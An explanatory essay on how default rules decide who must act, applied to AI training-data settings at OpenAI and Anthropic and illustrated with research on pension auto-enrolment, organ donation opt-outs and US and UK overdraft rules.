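# Who must act by default: how AI safety rules allocate the burden of acting

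## What a default is and whom it makes act

A default is what happens if the party entitled to choose does nothing. Every rule about AI has one, even if its drafters never considered it, because people ignore menus and companies skip tests, and something has to happen when they do. Anyone who wants a different outcome must act to get it, so whoever sets the default also decides who has to act.

ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, has a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". While it is on, OpenAI may use a person's conversations to train its models. According to OpenAI's help page *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting is on from the start for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Suppose a woman opens a free account, asks for help with a letter to her landlord, asks about a rash the next day, and never opens the settings menu. OpenAI may train on both conversations.

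Training a model means adjusting the many numbers inside it, using many examples, until its output comes closer to what its developer wants. Chats are useful examples because they show what people ask for and where the answers go wrong. Brigham Young University's guide *ChatGPT* describes the permission as covering any data a user shares, however sensitive or confidential.

### One setting under different rules

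The switch on a consumer account is an opt-out, so something happens unless the person objects. To object, the person opens the account menu, then Settings, then Data controls, and turns the switch off.

Under an opt-in, nothing happens to a person or their data unless they agree. OpenAI applies that rule to the accounts it sells to organisations, such as ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, and to its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. If the woman with the rash asks ChatGPT the same question through her employer's Enterprise account, and again leaves the settings unchanged, OpenAI does not train on it.

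Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, used to train on consumer chats only if users had turned on a setting that allowed it. Under terms that took effect on September 25, 2025, it may train on those chats unless users turn the setting off. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms.

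 The switch had the same two positions before and after. Only the result of leaving it alone changed.

Active choice is a design with no default, in which the person must answer before going on. For ChatGPT, it would be a sign-up screen with a yes and a no, neither selected in advance, and no way to start chatting until the person picked one. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes a US firm that required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. The firm still needed an outcome for employees who never returned the form, and it left them out of the plan. A chatbot company can avoid picking an answer for people who don't respond by withholding the chatbot until they do.

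Requiring everyone to answer takes up their time, and Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not be qualified to decide. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, adds that a person may prefer to leave a matter to someone else, and that overriding that preference can itself be paternalistic. He would decide whether to require a choice largely by comparing the burden of deciding with the harm from errors.

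Anthropic's 2025 privacy change is close to the border between active choice and opt-out. Bitdefender's *Anthropic Shifts Privacy Stance, Lets Users Share Data for AI Training* describes a decision about sharing data that became part of signing up for Claude or continuing to use it, with an on-screen toggle for existing users. Wheeler classes the same change as an opt-out. The classification depends on the toggle's initial setting. If it is already set to yes, a person who continues without reading has given permission, and the design is an opt-out with an extra screen.

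A mandatory rule is one that the parties cannot waive. A law that banned training on private chats even with the user's consent would be an example. OpenAI also has a few rules that users cannot change. It does not train on temporary chats while they remain temporary, whether the training switch is on or off. It may use content from sessions in Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, even when the switch is off, which it says helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. These rules are mandatory only for users, because OpenAI can change its own policy, whereas a statute would bind the company too.

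Defaults vary in how hard they are to leave. Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, calls the conditions a party must meet to leave a default "altering rules". Some are in law. A US seller, for example, can exclude the implied warranty of merchantability by mentioning merchantability in the contract. Others are in software, such as the confirmation box that Windows displays before it deletes a file. Altering rules can themselves be alterable, as when a program lets its user turn off future confirmations, but Ayres notes that the series of altering rules must end in one that nobody can alter.

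ChatGPT has altering rules that are easy to miss. A parent or workspace administrator may limit whether the user can change the switch. And if a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, that gives OpenAI permission to train on the entire conversation, although the user could easily think they were only commenting on one answer.

### Having to act and having to prove

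The burden of acting is the time, knowledge and effort needed to get a result other than the default. On ChatGPT, the clicks take little effort, but the user also has to know that voice mode has a separate control, and that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has another that the main switch does not affect. If she uses ChatGPT without signing in, her choice applies only in that browser.

Acting late also limits what a user can achieve. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that turning the setting off keeps new chats out of future training, but the user's data remains in models already trained and in training runs already under way. Under the 2025 terms, Anthropic also keeps the chats of users who refuse training for 30 days, and those of users who allow it for five years. How much burdens of this size keep people from switching is an empirical question.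 Researchers call this effect stickiness, meaning how far a default raises the share of people who end up with the option it selects.

The burden of proof, by contrast, is the duty to supply the evidence, and it falls on the party who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows that this burden can decide a case. Parents in Maryland disputed a school district's plan for their disabled son. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court returned the burden to the parents, following the ordinary American rule that it falls on the party seeking relief.

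The Court, ruling in a dispute over schooling, also remarked that very few cases end in a tie. Ties may be more common in disputes over what a new AI model could do if misused, because good evidence can be scarce.

The party who must start a process need not be the party who must prove something within it. People often confuse these two burdens because a burden of proof is also a kind of default, in which the missing act is producing evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that a plaintiff who has the burden of proof loses if nobody introduces any evidence.

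European data protection law puts them on different parties. Article 21 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, lets a person object when a company uses her personal data on the ground of its "legitimate interests", without asking for consent. *The right to object to processing of personal data*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that she must contact the company and give grounds that relate to her particular situation. The company must then stop, unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests or needs the data for legal claims.

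Suppose a developer is training on a man's public posts on the basis of legitimate interests, and he objects because they mention his illness. The developer replies that it has compelling reasons to continue, but the evidence for them is inconclusive, so the developer loses. If the man never objects, the developer never has to prove those reasons to him. The burden of proof therefore helps him only after he has acted. EU governments want to keep this arrangement for AI. Their negotiating position of October 2026 would expressly allow training on legitimate interests without consent and preserve the right to object, though *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) stresses that the position is not yet law.

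### Three questions for any rule

Ayres holds that a well-informed lawyer must be able to answer three questions about a contract rule: what the law presumes, whether the parties can depart from it, and by what steps. They carry over to AI with one adjustment. Many people whom an AI system affects have no contract with its developer and no switch to flip, so it makes sense to merge his last two questions and add one about consequences:

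1. What happens if nobody acts?
2. Who can change that, and at what cost?
3. Who bears the result?

The party that has to act may be a user, a rights holder (the person or company that owns the copyright in a work), the developer that trains the model, or a business that builds on it. Such a business might be a bank that runs its customer assistant on another company's model and controls settings its customers never see. A regulator can act where the law gives it the power. An injured person can go to court, even if they never used the system that did the harm. For example, a fraud victim may have been deceived by messages that the fraudster wrote with a chatbot.

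Much of the law on testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though each law defines them differently. Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for failures, such as ignoring safety instructions, before the developer makes it available outside the company.

The table gives one common arrangement in each of five areas. Other arrangements exist in all of them.

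| Area | What happens if nobody acts? | Who can change that, and at what cost? | Who bears the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data for training, under an opt-out | The developer may train on the chats | The user, by finding the setting in time | The user, whose earlier chats stay in finished models |
| Published works for training, under an opt-out | The developer may copy the work | The rights holder, by reserving rights in a form that counts | The rights holder, whose work goes into the model |
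| Built-in safety features | The features stay on | The developer or the business that builds on the model, and sometimes the user, by changing a setting | Users, who get the protection and also any needless refusals |
| Pre-release testing, where no law requires it | The developer may release the model untested | The developer, by spending time and money, or a regulator with the power to demand tests | Users and the public |
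| Liability, under the ordinary rule for lawsuits | The loss stays with the injured person | The injured person, by suing and proving the claim | The injured person, unless the claim succeeds |

Silence leaves the developer free to go ahead in most of these rows, but a legislature could reverse any of them. If the law required a developer to pass a test before release, the developer would carry the burden of acting, because the model would stay inside the company until it passed. This protective default would also leave some people worse off, including those who could have used the model during the delay, and they can be harder to identify than the victim of an accident.

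The person who chooses can also be different from the person who bears the result. Ayres gives the example of recorded telephone calls, which some US states allow if one participant consents and others allow only if everyone on the line does. He argues that where harm to outsiders is serious, lawmakers can forbid parties to leave the default or deliberately make leaving it difficult. ChatGPT's training switch works like the one-consent rule. A user who tells the chatbot about her sister's divorce decides, by flipping the switch or ignoring it, whether OpenAI may train on the story. The sister cannot use that switch. In Europe she could object under Article 21 if OpenAI relied on legitimate interests, but she would first have to learn about the conversation.

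## How strongly defaults hold individual people

On average, a default determines the outcome for roughly a quarter of the people who face it, but that share varies greatly between choices. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering a total of 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out, for choices such as green electricity tariffs, flu vaccination and organ donation.

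The average effect was d = 0.68. The statistic, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average:

d = (average under opt-out − average under opt-in) ÷ standard deviation

If choices follow a bell curve, an effect size of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83) puts the average person in the opt-out group above about 75% of the opt-in group.

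In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, switching from an opt-in to an opt-out raised take-up by about 27 percentage points. Suppose 40 out of 100 people would sign up for an option under an opt-in. Under an opt-out, about 67 would have it. If nobody reacts against the default, 40 people have the option either way, 33 avoid it either way, and the default determines whether the other 27 have it.

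Effects in individual studies often differed greatly from the average. In 46 of the 58 datasets the default had a significant effect in the expected direction, and in ten it had no significant effect. In the remaining two, fewer people took the option when it was preselected. An estimated 98% of the variation between results (the I² statistic) reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that someone who sets a default may get an effect much larger or much smaller than the average.

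The pool also has gaps that matter for AI. It contains no chatbot settings, because the search for studies ended in May 2017. Every study compared opt-in with opt-out, so the 27 points measure the difference between those two defaults. They don't show which default is closer to what people would choose if they had to answer.

### Whether publication bias explains the effect

Journals prefer positive results, so an average of published studies can overstate an effect or show one that doesn't exist. In 2022 this concern led to a public dispute about nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. A default that people can easily opt out of is one kind of nudge.

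Mertens and colleagues averaged 447 effects of nudging and found d = 0.43, a result that Data Colada, a blog about research methods, later criticised. Two groups re-estimated the average with statistical models that allow for unpublished failures. Szászi and colleagues got −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Maier, Bartoš and colleagues got 0.04 in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022).

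Data Colada objected to averaging interventions that have so little in common. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and his colleagues agreed that the differences between studies are an important issue. Their original letter, as quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022), had already reported varying effects in every category and domain except finance, and accepted that some nudges might therefore work.

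The average effect across all nudges can be near zero even if defaults have a large effect, provided the other nudges do very little. So the 2022 replies don't refute the default effect, but they give reason to ask whether the 0.68 estimate would hold up under the same analysis.

Jachimowicz and colleagues ran two checks of their own. The first, called trim-and-fill, looks for gaps in the spread of results that unpublished studies would fill. It suggested that eight studies with large effects were missing, and that adding them would raise the average to 0.80. The second looked for lopsidedness in the results and found none. These findings are only partly reassuring, because the team warns that such checks can mislead when results vary this much, and because neither check is the kind of model that brought the general average down to zero.

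Other evidence on nudges doesn't fill the gap. DellaVigna and Linos found smaller effects in trials run by government nudge units than in academic studies, and attributed 60 to 70% of the difference to publication bias. But they excluded nudges that change a default. More recently, after adjusting for publication bias, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

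The 27-point figure may well be too high. But publication bias is much less likely to have produced the whole effect, because company payroll records, which cover nearly every new employee at a firm, show some very large jumps when the default changes.

### Ease, endorsement and endowment

Jachimowicz and colleagues considered three ways a default can work. *Ease* means that keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. *Endorsement* means that people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. *Endowment* means that people treat the default as something they already have, so leaving it feels like a loss.

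Few of the original experiments had measured these routes, so two trained coders from outside the author team read each study and rated how strongly each route had probably operated. Studies rated one point higher for endorsement, on a scale from zero to two, had effects about 0.32 larger in d. Where the coders judged that endowment played a role, effects were about 0.31 larger, though this result weakened in a robustness check. Ratings for ease did not predict effect size.

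Hard-to-find settings may still be harmful despite this finding. The ratings were informed guesses, and the experiments seldom varied the effort of leaving the default, so the coders had little variation to detect. Real institutions vary that effort a great deal. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. ChatGPT's separate controls for voice mode and Codex also add effort, though much less.

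Endorsement depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the person setting them. OpenAI's label for its training switch, "Improve the model for everyone", could therefore have opposite effects on different users. A user who trusts the company may take the setting as advice, while a suspicious one may take it as a reason to turn the switch off.

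Distrust may also help explain why some defaults backfire. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) report in *Does changing defaults save lives?* that when the Netherlands moved to an opt-out system for organ donation, many registered donors changed their status to non-donor. Steffel et al. suggest that some people see such a default as an intrusion by the government and push back.

Defaults also had larger effects on consumer decisions and smaller ones on environmental decisions, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment than about products. If so, defaults on AI training data should hold quite well, since many users have never had a reason to form a view, but this is a guess. Accounting for all the factors that Jachimowicz and colleagues coded lowered the I² only from 98% to 92%, so nobody can yet predict the strength of a new default from its description.

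### Retirement saving over several years

Many US employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs up new employees unless they decline. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) found that participation was significantly higher under this rule.

Madrian and Shea also found that a substantial fraction of automatically enrolled employees kept both the employer's default contribution rate and its default investment fund, although few employees hired earlier had chosen that combination. They attributed this partly to inertia and partly to how employees perceived the default. The second explanation is close to what Jachimowicz and colleagues call endorsement.

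The finding strongly influenced policy. US law now requires most 401(k) plans established after December 29, 2022 to enrol employees automatically and to raise their contributions over time unless they opt out.

Participation is only a step towards having money in old age, though. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tracked savings at nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both between 2005 and 2011. Each policy applied only to employees hired after a certain date, which created a natural experiment. The team compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

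To compare people who stayed for different lengths of time, the team calculated how much each would have accumulated with a steady 5% return, subtracted withdrawals, and found the constant saving rate that would have produced the same sum. The average gain is 2.6% of income when projected from the first year alone, assuming that 85% of employees accept automatic increases. It falls to 0.6% once the calculation includes later choices, job changes and withdrawals.

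At one firm, which the paper calls Firm A, automatic enrolment had a large effect on participation but a much smaller one on contributions. In the fourth month, the share of employees contributing was 72 percentage points higher among those hired under automatic enrolment. But the preselected rate was only 2% of pay, so average contributions, including the employer's match, rose by 1.6% of income. About a fifth of the new employees had left by then, before the default could affect them.

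People who were not automatically enrolled also mostly caught up. At Firm D, which set a higher default of 5%, the gap in average contributions was 2.3% of income when the deadline for opting out passed, and 0.6% by the end of the first year. Participation was still higher among the automatically enrolled, so the small gap suggests to Choi and colleagues that the default led some of them to contribute less than they would otherwise have chosen.

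Employees were much less likely to stay with automatic increases than with automatic enrolment. In a wider sample of 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third, whereas earlier research had suggested about 85% would accept. Acceptance is higher, at 60 to 63%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues think this may be because the employees in their sample noticed each increase more. Even with Vanguard's acceptance rates, the gain at firms that introduced both policies is only 1.1% of income.

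Job changes removed much of what remained. Depending on the firm, 43% to 90% of employees left within five years, and many forfeited matching contributions by leaving early. When employees left, 42% of the money in their accounts came out as cash. Some employees did not choose to cash out, because the law allowed employers to close accounts holding less than $1,000 and send the balance by cheque.

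Nine firms are a small sample, and the 0.6% estimate is based on the assumption that people behave the same way in every later job. However, records from larger groups of employers show similar rates of withdrawal and forfeiture, so the effect is unlikely to have shrunk only at these firms. Automatic enrolment still raised saving on average, but by less than a quarter of what the first-year figures implied.

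### Organ donation, from consent to transplant

The most famous evidence that defaults affect people's choices comes from organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent rates in 11 European countries. Consent averaged 98% in the seven countries where people had to opt out and about 15% in the four where they had to opt in, according to *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024).

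Collins's *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?* criticises popular accounts that present these figures as the share of people willing to donate. The 98% includes everyone who did nothing, even people who had never heard of the rule.

Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state and deciding whether to be donors. 42% agreed under an opt-in rule, 82% under an opt-out rule, and 79% in a third group that had to choose with no default. So for this question, the opt-out rule came closer to what people chose without a default.

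But the question was hypothetical, and people could answer it with a click. Steffel and colleagues describe a British experiment with 4,005 adults that offered to send people to the official donor registry. When the visit was preselected, about 50% more people agreed to go, but fewer than 1% of all participants completed the registration.

Even real consent also doesn't guarantee a donation. A hospital needs trained staff and a way to find a recipient in time, and in most countries doctors consult the family. Relatives can be more hesitant under an opt-out system, because they can't tell whether the dead person wanted to donate or just never filled in the form to opt out.

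Dallacker and colleagues therefore counted donors instead of registrations. They studied deceased donors in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, all of which had switched from opt-in to opt-out, and compared each country with its own earlier trend. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the rule. The switch was associated with a 1.7% fall in those odds, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. Donations did not start to grow faster afterwards.

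The study cites Spain, which has the world's highest organ donation rate and adopted an opt-out in 1979. Donations there began to rise only ten years later, after the country had built a network of transplant coordinators. The study's main weakness is that only five of the 39 countries with an opt-out had usable data from before and after a real change in practice.

Schulze Spuentrup (2023), in *Does Implementing Opt-Out Solve The Organ Shortage Problem?*, reached the opposite conclusion about two of the same countries, Argentina and Wales. She compared each with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries that kept their rules and whose donation rates had previously moved in step with its own. Her "synthetic Argentina" was 54% Scotland and 27% Germany, with smaller shares of Northern Ireland and Ireland. After the switch, Argentina averaged 13.9 donors per million people, 40% more than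 the synthetic version's 9.9. For Wales the difference was 34%.

Schulze Spuentrup left out Chile because it had also begun giving registered donors priority for transplants, and Uruguay because it had a partial opt-out before the full one. Both are good reasons not to treat all five of Dallacker and colleagues' countries as clean tests of a default.

Her own two cases also have problems. Argentina's donation rate was already rising before the law changed, and the country introduced a donor registry at the same time. When she moved the reform date back to 2003 as a test, the donation rates of real and synthetic Argentina still diverged. She reads this as an early effect of the public debate, but it could equally reflect some other improvement in Argentine hospitals. For Wales, she had only four years of data after the change.

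She also applied the method to 12 countries that had not changed their rules, to see how often a gap of this size appears without a reform. Wales ranked first of 13 on the relevant measure and Argentina second. This is only modest support, since any given country would rank first by chance about one time in 13.

Steffel and colleagues reviewed 14 studies comparing countries and found donation rates about 30% higher on average in those with an opt-out system. Those countries may also differ in ways that no study has fully measured, so Dallacker and colleagues instead followed each country over time. Estimates of the effect on deceased donation range from zero to about 40%, while the gap in recorded consent exceeds 80 percentage points.

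A default can also affect people it was never aimed at. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to an opt-out default for deceased organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept an opt-in. The number of deceased donors rose by 1.2 per million people, which was not statistically significant. The number of living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 4.6 per million, a statistically significant drop of 29%.

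The researchers think people under an opt-out system believe the organ shortage has been solved and so feel less need to volunteer as living donors. Their surveys and experiments support this explanation, though they found the effect mainly in willingness to donate to friends and strangers rather than close family. The size of the fall in living donors is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 8.6 per million. England, the Netherlands and Scotland also switched to opt-out during the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted transplants everywhere but not necessarily to the same degree.

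Even if the estimates are right, they don't show that the switch led to more deaths overall. The fall in total donors was not significant, and a deceased donor can provide two kidneys, while a living donor provides one. However, patients tend to live longer with a kidney from a living donor.

### Keeping a setting, changing behaviour and changing the outcome

A default can have three separate effects, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. It can make people keep a setting, such as being enrolled in a pension or listed on a donor register. It can change what they or others then do, such as how much they save or whether a family agrees to donation. And it can change the outcome the policy was meant to improve, such as income in retirement or lives saved.

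How much the first effect changes the outcome depends on who else has to act. A registered donor's organs reach a patient only if relatives, doctors and a transplant service all act too. But when a ChatGPT user leaves the training switch on, OpenAI may use her conversations without needing anyone else's agreement. The setting therefore almost entirely determines whether her messages can go into training, and if that is what she cares about, the research on which settings people keep applies to her fairly directly.

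That research doesn't measure whether the extra conversations make the model better or how often training on them exposes private information, so a regulator needs separate evidence on both.

A protective setting has to work through more steps before it reduces harm. If most teenagers keep a restricted account, that shows only that the default holds. They might still spend the same hours online, open a second account with a false age, or come to no less harm. Their parents might also supervise them less because they assume the setting has solved the problem, much as people under an opt-out seem to assume that the organ shortage is over. A regulator who counts only the accounts with the setting on would miss these effects.

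In the pension and organ-donation cases, the institution that set the default also wanted people to keep it. When a legislature sets a protective default and leaves a company to run it, the company may not want people to keep it. If overdraft cover is off by default, for instance, a bank that earns fees from it has a strong incentive to persuade customers to turn it on.

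## How firms move people out of a protective default

In 2010 the United States made overdraft cover on debit cards opt-in, and many banks that earned fees from it tried to sign customers up. Willis (2013) studied the results in *When Nudges Fail* and calls the new rule a slippery default, meaning a protective default that people are easily led to leave, often by a firm that profits when they do.

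An overdraft occurs when a customer spends more than the account holds and the bank covers the difference, usually for a fee. At banks that a US regulator studied in 2006, the median debit card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. That fee is 135% of the amount borrowed, or an annual rate of about 7,000% if the customer repaid in a week.

About 75% of customers did not overdraw that year. The 14% who overdrew five times or more paid over 90% of the overdraft fees, and they were disproportionately poor and from ethnic minorities.

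### What the overdraft rule required

Before 2010, most banks decided for themselves whether to let a card payment overdraw an account, and charged a fee if they did. Under a Federal Reserve rule that took effect that year, a bank could charge for an overdraft at a cash machine or on a one-off card purchase only if the customer had agreed beforehand. Without that agreement, banks generally declined the payment. The rule did not cover cheques and scheduled payments, because consumers had told the Federal Reserve that they wanted rent and mortgage payments to go through.

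The Federal Reserve expected customers to stay with the default because people tended to stay in pensions that enrolled them automatically, and it cited Madrian and Shea's study among its evidence. It also tried to stop banks from getting around the rule. Customers had to take a definite step to agree, so a clause in the small print was not enough. The bank had to explain the fees in a separate notice, then confirm the customer's choice and tell them they could change their mind. It also had to offer the same account terms to people who did not sign up.

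### How banks presented the choice

Banks first made signing up almost effortless. They sent out stamped reply cards, put a button on cash machines, and telephoned customers who often overdrew. The rule also let banks require anyone opening an account to say whether they wanted to sign up, and some banks blocked online banking until existing customers had answered too. Both groups had to make an active choice instead of getting the protective default automatically.

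Declining didn't always stop the marketing. In one survey, almost half of the people who had signed up said they did so at least partly to stop it.

Banks also used wording that worked against the default. They could collect agreements before the rule took effect, when customers still had overdraft cover, so they could present signing up as a way to keep it. One bank's headline was "Don't lose your ATM & Debit Card Overdraft Protection". A bank employee said almost everyone agreed once they heard that their account would stay exactly as it was. This is the endowment effect that Jachimowicz and colleagues describe, except that here it pulled people away from the legal default.

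Even the Federal Reserve's model form helped the banks. It had one box for customers who wanted cover and another for those who didn't, but no explanation of what would happen if a customer ticked neither.

Many customers misunderstood the overdraft cover they were signing up for. Nearly two-thirds of those who signed up said one reason was to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the rule did not affect. About as many, 60%, said one reason was to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, but no such fee existed. In 2012, over half of the people who reported paying an overdraft fee on a card or cash machine transaction did not believe they had ever agreed to the cover.

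Much of Willis's evidence on sales tactics comes from bank leaflets, press reports and customer complaints. It shows that some banks used these methods, but not how many.

### Who signed up and what it cost them

The people the rule was meant to protect were the most likely to give up its protection. By the end of 2010, 15% of all accounts at a group of large banks were signed up for overdraft cover. Among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of that year, the rate was 45%, and it reached 66% at the banks with the highest sign-up rates. Small community banks that offered overdraft cover reported a rate of 60% across all their accounts.

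Heavy overdrafters who signed up for overdraft coverage gave up a large saving. Good Morning America quotes a 2013 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, which found that heavy overdrafters' fees fell in the second half of 2010 whether or not they had signed up, but fell by an average of $347 more for those who had not.

Later data show the same gap. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2014), accounts with cover had seven times as many overdrafts that led to a fee as accounts without it. Signing up doesn't explain the whole gap, since people who expect to run short of money have more reason to want cover. But the loans were very expensive for anyone who took them. The CFPB (2014) calculated that borrowing $24 for three days at the median fee of $34 amounts to an annual rate of 17,000%.

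Willis concludes that the rule largely failed the frequent overdrafters it was written for. She does not claim that every customer who signed up made a mistake, because people can make a good choice for a bad reason.

### Four conditions for failure

To explain why the pension default held better than the overdraft default, Willis identifies four conditions under which a protective default is likely to fail: a motivated firm opposes it, the firm has access to the consumer, the decision is confusing, and the consumer's preferences are uncertain.

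Her best evidence on motive comes from credit cards, where another US rule set nearly the same default. It barred card companies from charging a fee for spending over the credit limit unless the customer had agreed. This also threatened a source of fees, but the law in effect capped the fee at $35 a month as well, and most card companies decided that persuading customers to sign up was not worth the cost.

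Access matters because a customer is likely to open a letter from her own bank and can accept its offer immediately. But a firm can sometimes get access without a formal role. When Sweden began requiring people to invest part of their pension, it put those who made no choice into a cheap default fund. Private funds advertised heavily, and the most expensive ones were very successful at drawing people out of the default. The Swedish government had also encouraged people to choose their own funds, so advertising was not the only reason they left.

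Confusion and uncertain preferences help firms move people out of a default, but they also make defaults stickier when nobody opposes them. Employees understand pensions about as poorly as bank customers understand overdrafts. People who are unsure what they want are easy to move, and whether they end up in the default or out of it depends on who is trying to move them.

People with firm plans are hard to move into or out of a default. In one experiment, low-income tax filers who had part of their refund placed in savings by default saved no more than those who had to opt in. This was probably because they had already decided how to spend the money.

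### Leaving without knowing what is lost

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) argue in *Rethinking Nudge* that people often leave a default without having learned enough to want something else. They distinguish the mechanical cost of leaving, such as ticking a box, from the information cost of finding out which option is better. A high mechanical cost keeps people in the default. If leaving is easy but information is hard to get, people may stay ignorant and leave anyway, which Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call uninformed opt-out.

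Their numerical example shows that this can happen even when everyone is rational. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would each lose 10 by leaving a default, and the other 40 would each gain 20. Leaving takes effort worth 1. Nobody knows which group they belong to, but everyone knows the proportions. The average benefit of leaving is

0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 − 1 = 1

Leaving has an average benefit of 1 and staying has none, so all 100 people leave, and 60 of them end up 11 worse off. If they knew their own group, only the 40 who gain would leave, and the average benefit across all 100 would be 0.4 × (20 − 1) = 7.6. Knowing is therefore worth 7.6 − 1 = 6.6 to each person. If finding out costs more than 6.6, they will all leave without knowing their group.

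The overdraft case is worse than this example. A few people lose a lot from overdraft cover and most gain a little, so Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think an uninformed customer with accurate beliefs about the odds would probably decline it. They suspect many of the frequent overdrafters who signed up had inaccurate beliefs, which banks encouraged by calling the product "protection" and describing it as free. They accept that some may have known from experience that they wanted the cover.

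This explains why the extra notice and consent step had so little effect. Both made leaving the default take more effort, but a bank could remove most of that effort with a stamped reply card. Neither included the information a customer needed, which was how often she was likely to overdraw.

### Whether the overdraft rule still helped

Sarin challenges this pessimism most directly in *Making Consumer Finance Work*, calling the overdraft rule "a resounding success". Before the rule, banks enrolled customers in overdraft cover automatically. Afterwards, only 16% of accounts had it. In the following year, banks' income from service charges on deposit accounts, which include overdraft fees, fell by 14%.

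Banks had warned that they would recover any lost fees elsewhere, but Sarin finds no evidence that they did. Free current accounts did become much rarer after 2010, but mainly at banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Those banks also faced a new cap on what they could charge shops for debit card payments. Smaller banks were exempt from the cap but not from the overdraft rule, and they depended more on overdraft fees. If the overdraft rule had caused this decline, free accounts should have become much rarer at small banks too.

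She argues that customers compare monthly charges but ignore overdraft fees, so a bank that replaced hidden fees with visible ones would risk losing customers.

Sarin and Willis disagree less about the facts than about what to compare them with. Both use the CFPB's finding that 45% of heavy overdrafters signed up for overdraft coverage. Willis also cites an estimate that banks' overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, which is close to Sarin's figure for service charges. Willis considers this drop disappointingly small compared with the effect of automatic pension enrolment, while Sarin considers it a real saving that banks did not recoup.

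The fall in income was much smaller than the fall in the number of accounts with cover, partly because most of the accounts that lost cover had rarely been charged a fee. Banks could also still charge for overdrafts on cheques and scheduled payments. Sarin's estimate compares income before and after the rule, with no group of banks exempt from it, so the recession may explain some of the drop. She also acknowledges that the effects of the overdraft rule are hard to separate from those of the debit card cap, because both came at around the same time.

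Still, Sarin is more convincing on whether the rule was worth having. If 45% of heavy overdrafters signed up, the rule protected the other 55%, whom banks could have charged under the old default. Willis is right that the rule worked least well for the people who needed it most.

It is harder to say whether those who signed up were worse off. Sarin cites Sunstein's suggestion that it may be sensible for some frequent overdrafters to want cover, since they might otherwise borrow elsewhere at similar rates. But Willis cites transaction records showing that most people have cheaper money available in another account or on a credit card on the day they overdraw.

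### Text alerts in the UK

British regulators tried a different protection, a text message warning customers in time to avoid a charge. The UK distinguishes arranged overdrafts, which customers agree with their bank in advance, from unarranged ones. Banks also charge for "unpaid items", payments they refuse because there isn't enough money in the account.

From 2013, major banks offered alerts to customers who asked for them. *Two Studies of Overdraft Alerts* (Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 3 to 8% signed up. The competition regulator then ordered banks to enrol customers automatically in alerts for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by February 2018. Customers could still opt out. In trials at two large banks, fewer than 2% did so at the bank where they had to go online, and fewer than 10% at the bank where they could also reply to a text.

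The trials covered about 1.3 million customers. In one, the researchers randomly chose some customers to receive the alerts before the deadline and compared their charges with those of customers who did not yet have alerts. Other trials tested alerts for arranged overdrafts and early warnings of a low balance. At two banks that had enrolled customers in stages, the researchers also compared customers who already had alerts with those still waiting for them.

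*Sending out an SMS* (Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Automatic enrolment in alerts that arrived just in time for customers to act reduced charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 17 to 19%. Alerts about arranged overdrafts reduced arranged overdraft charges by 4 to 8%. Across the whole market, these reductions would save customers £170 million to £240 million a year. Early warnings added no statistically significant benefit, though the study could not rule out a useful one.

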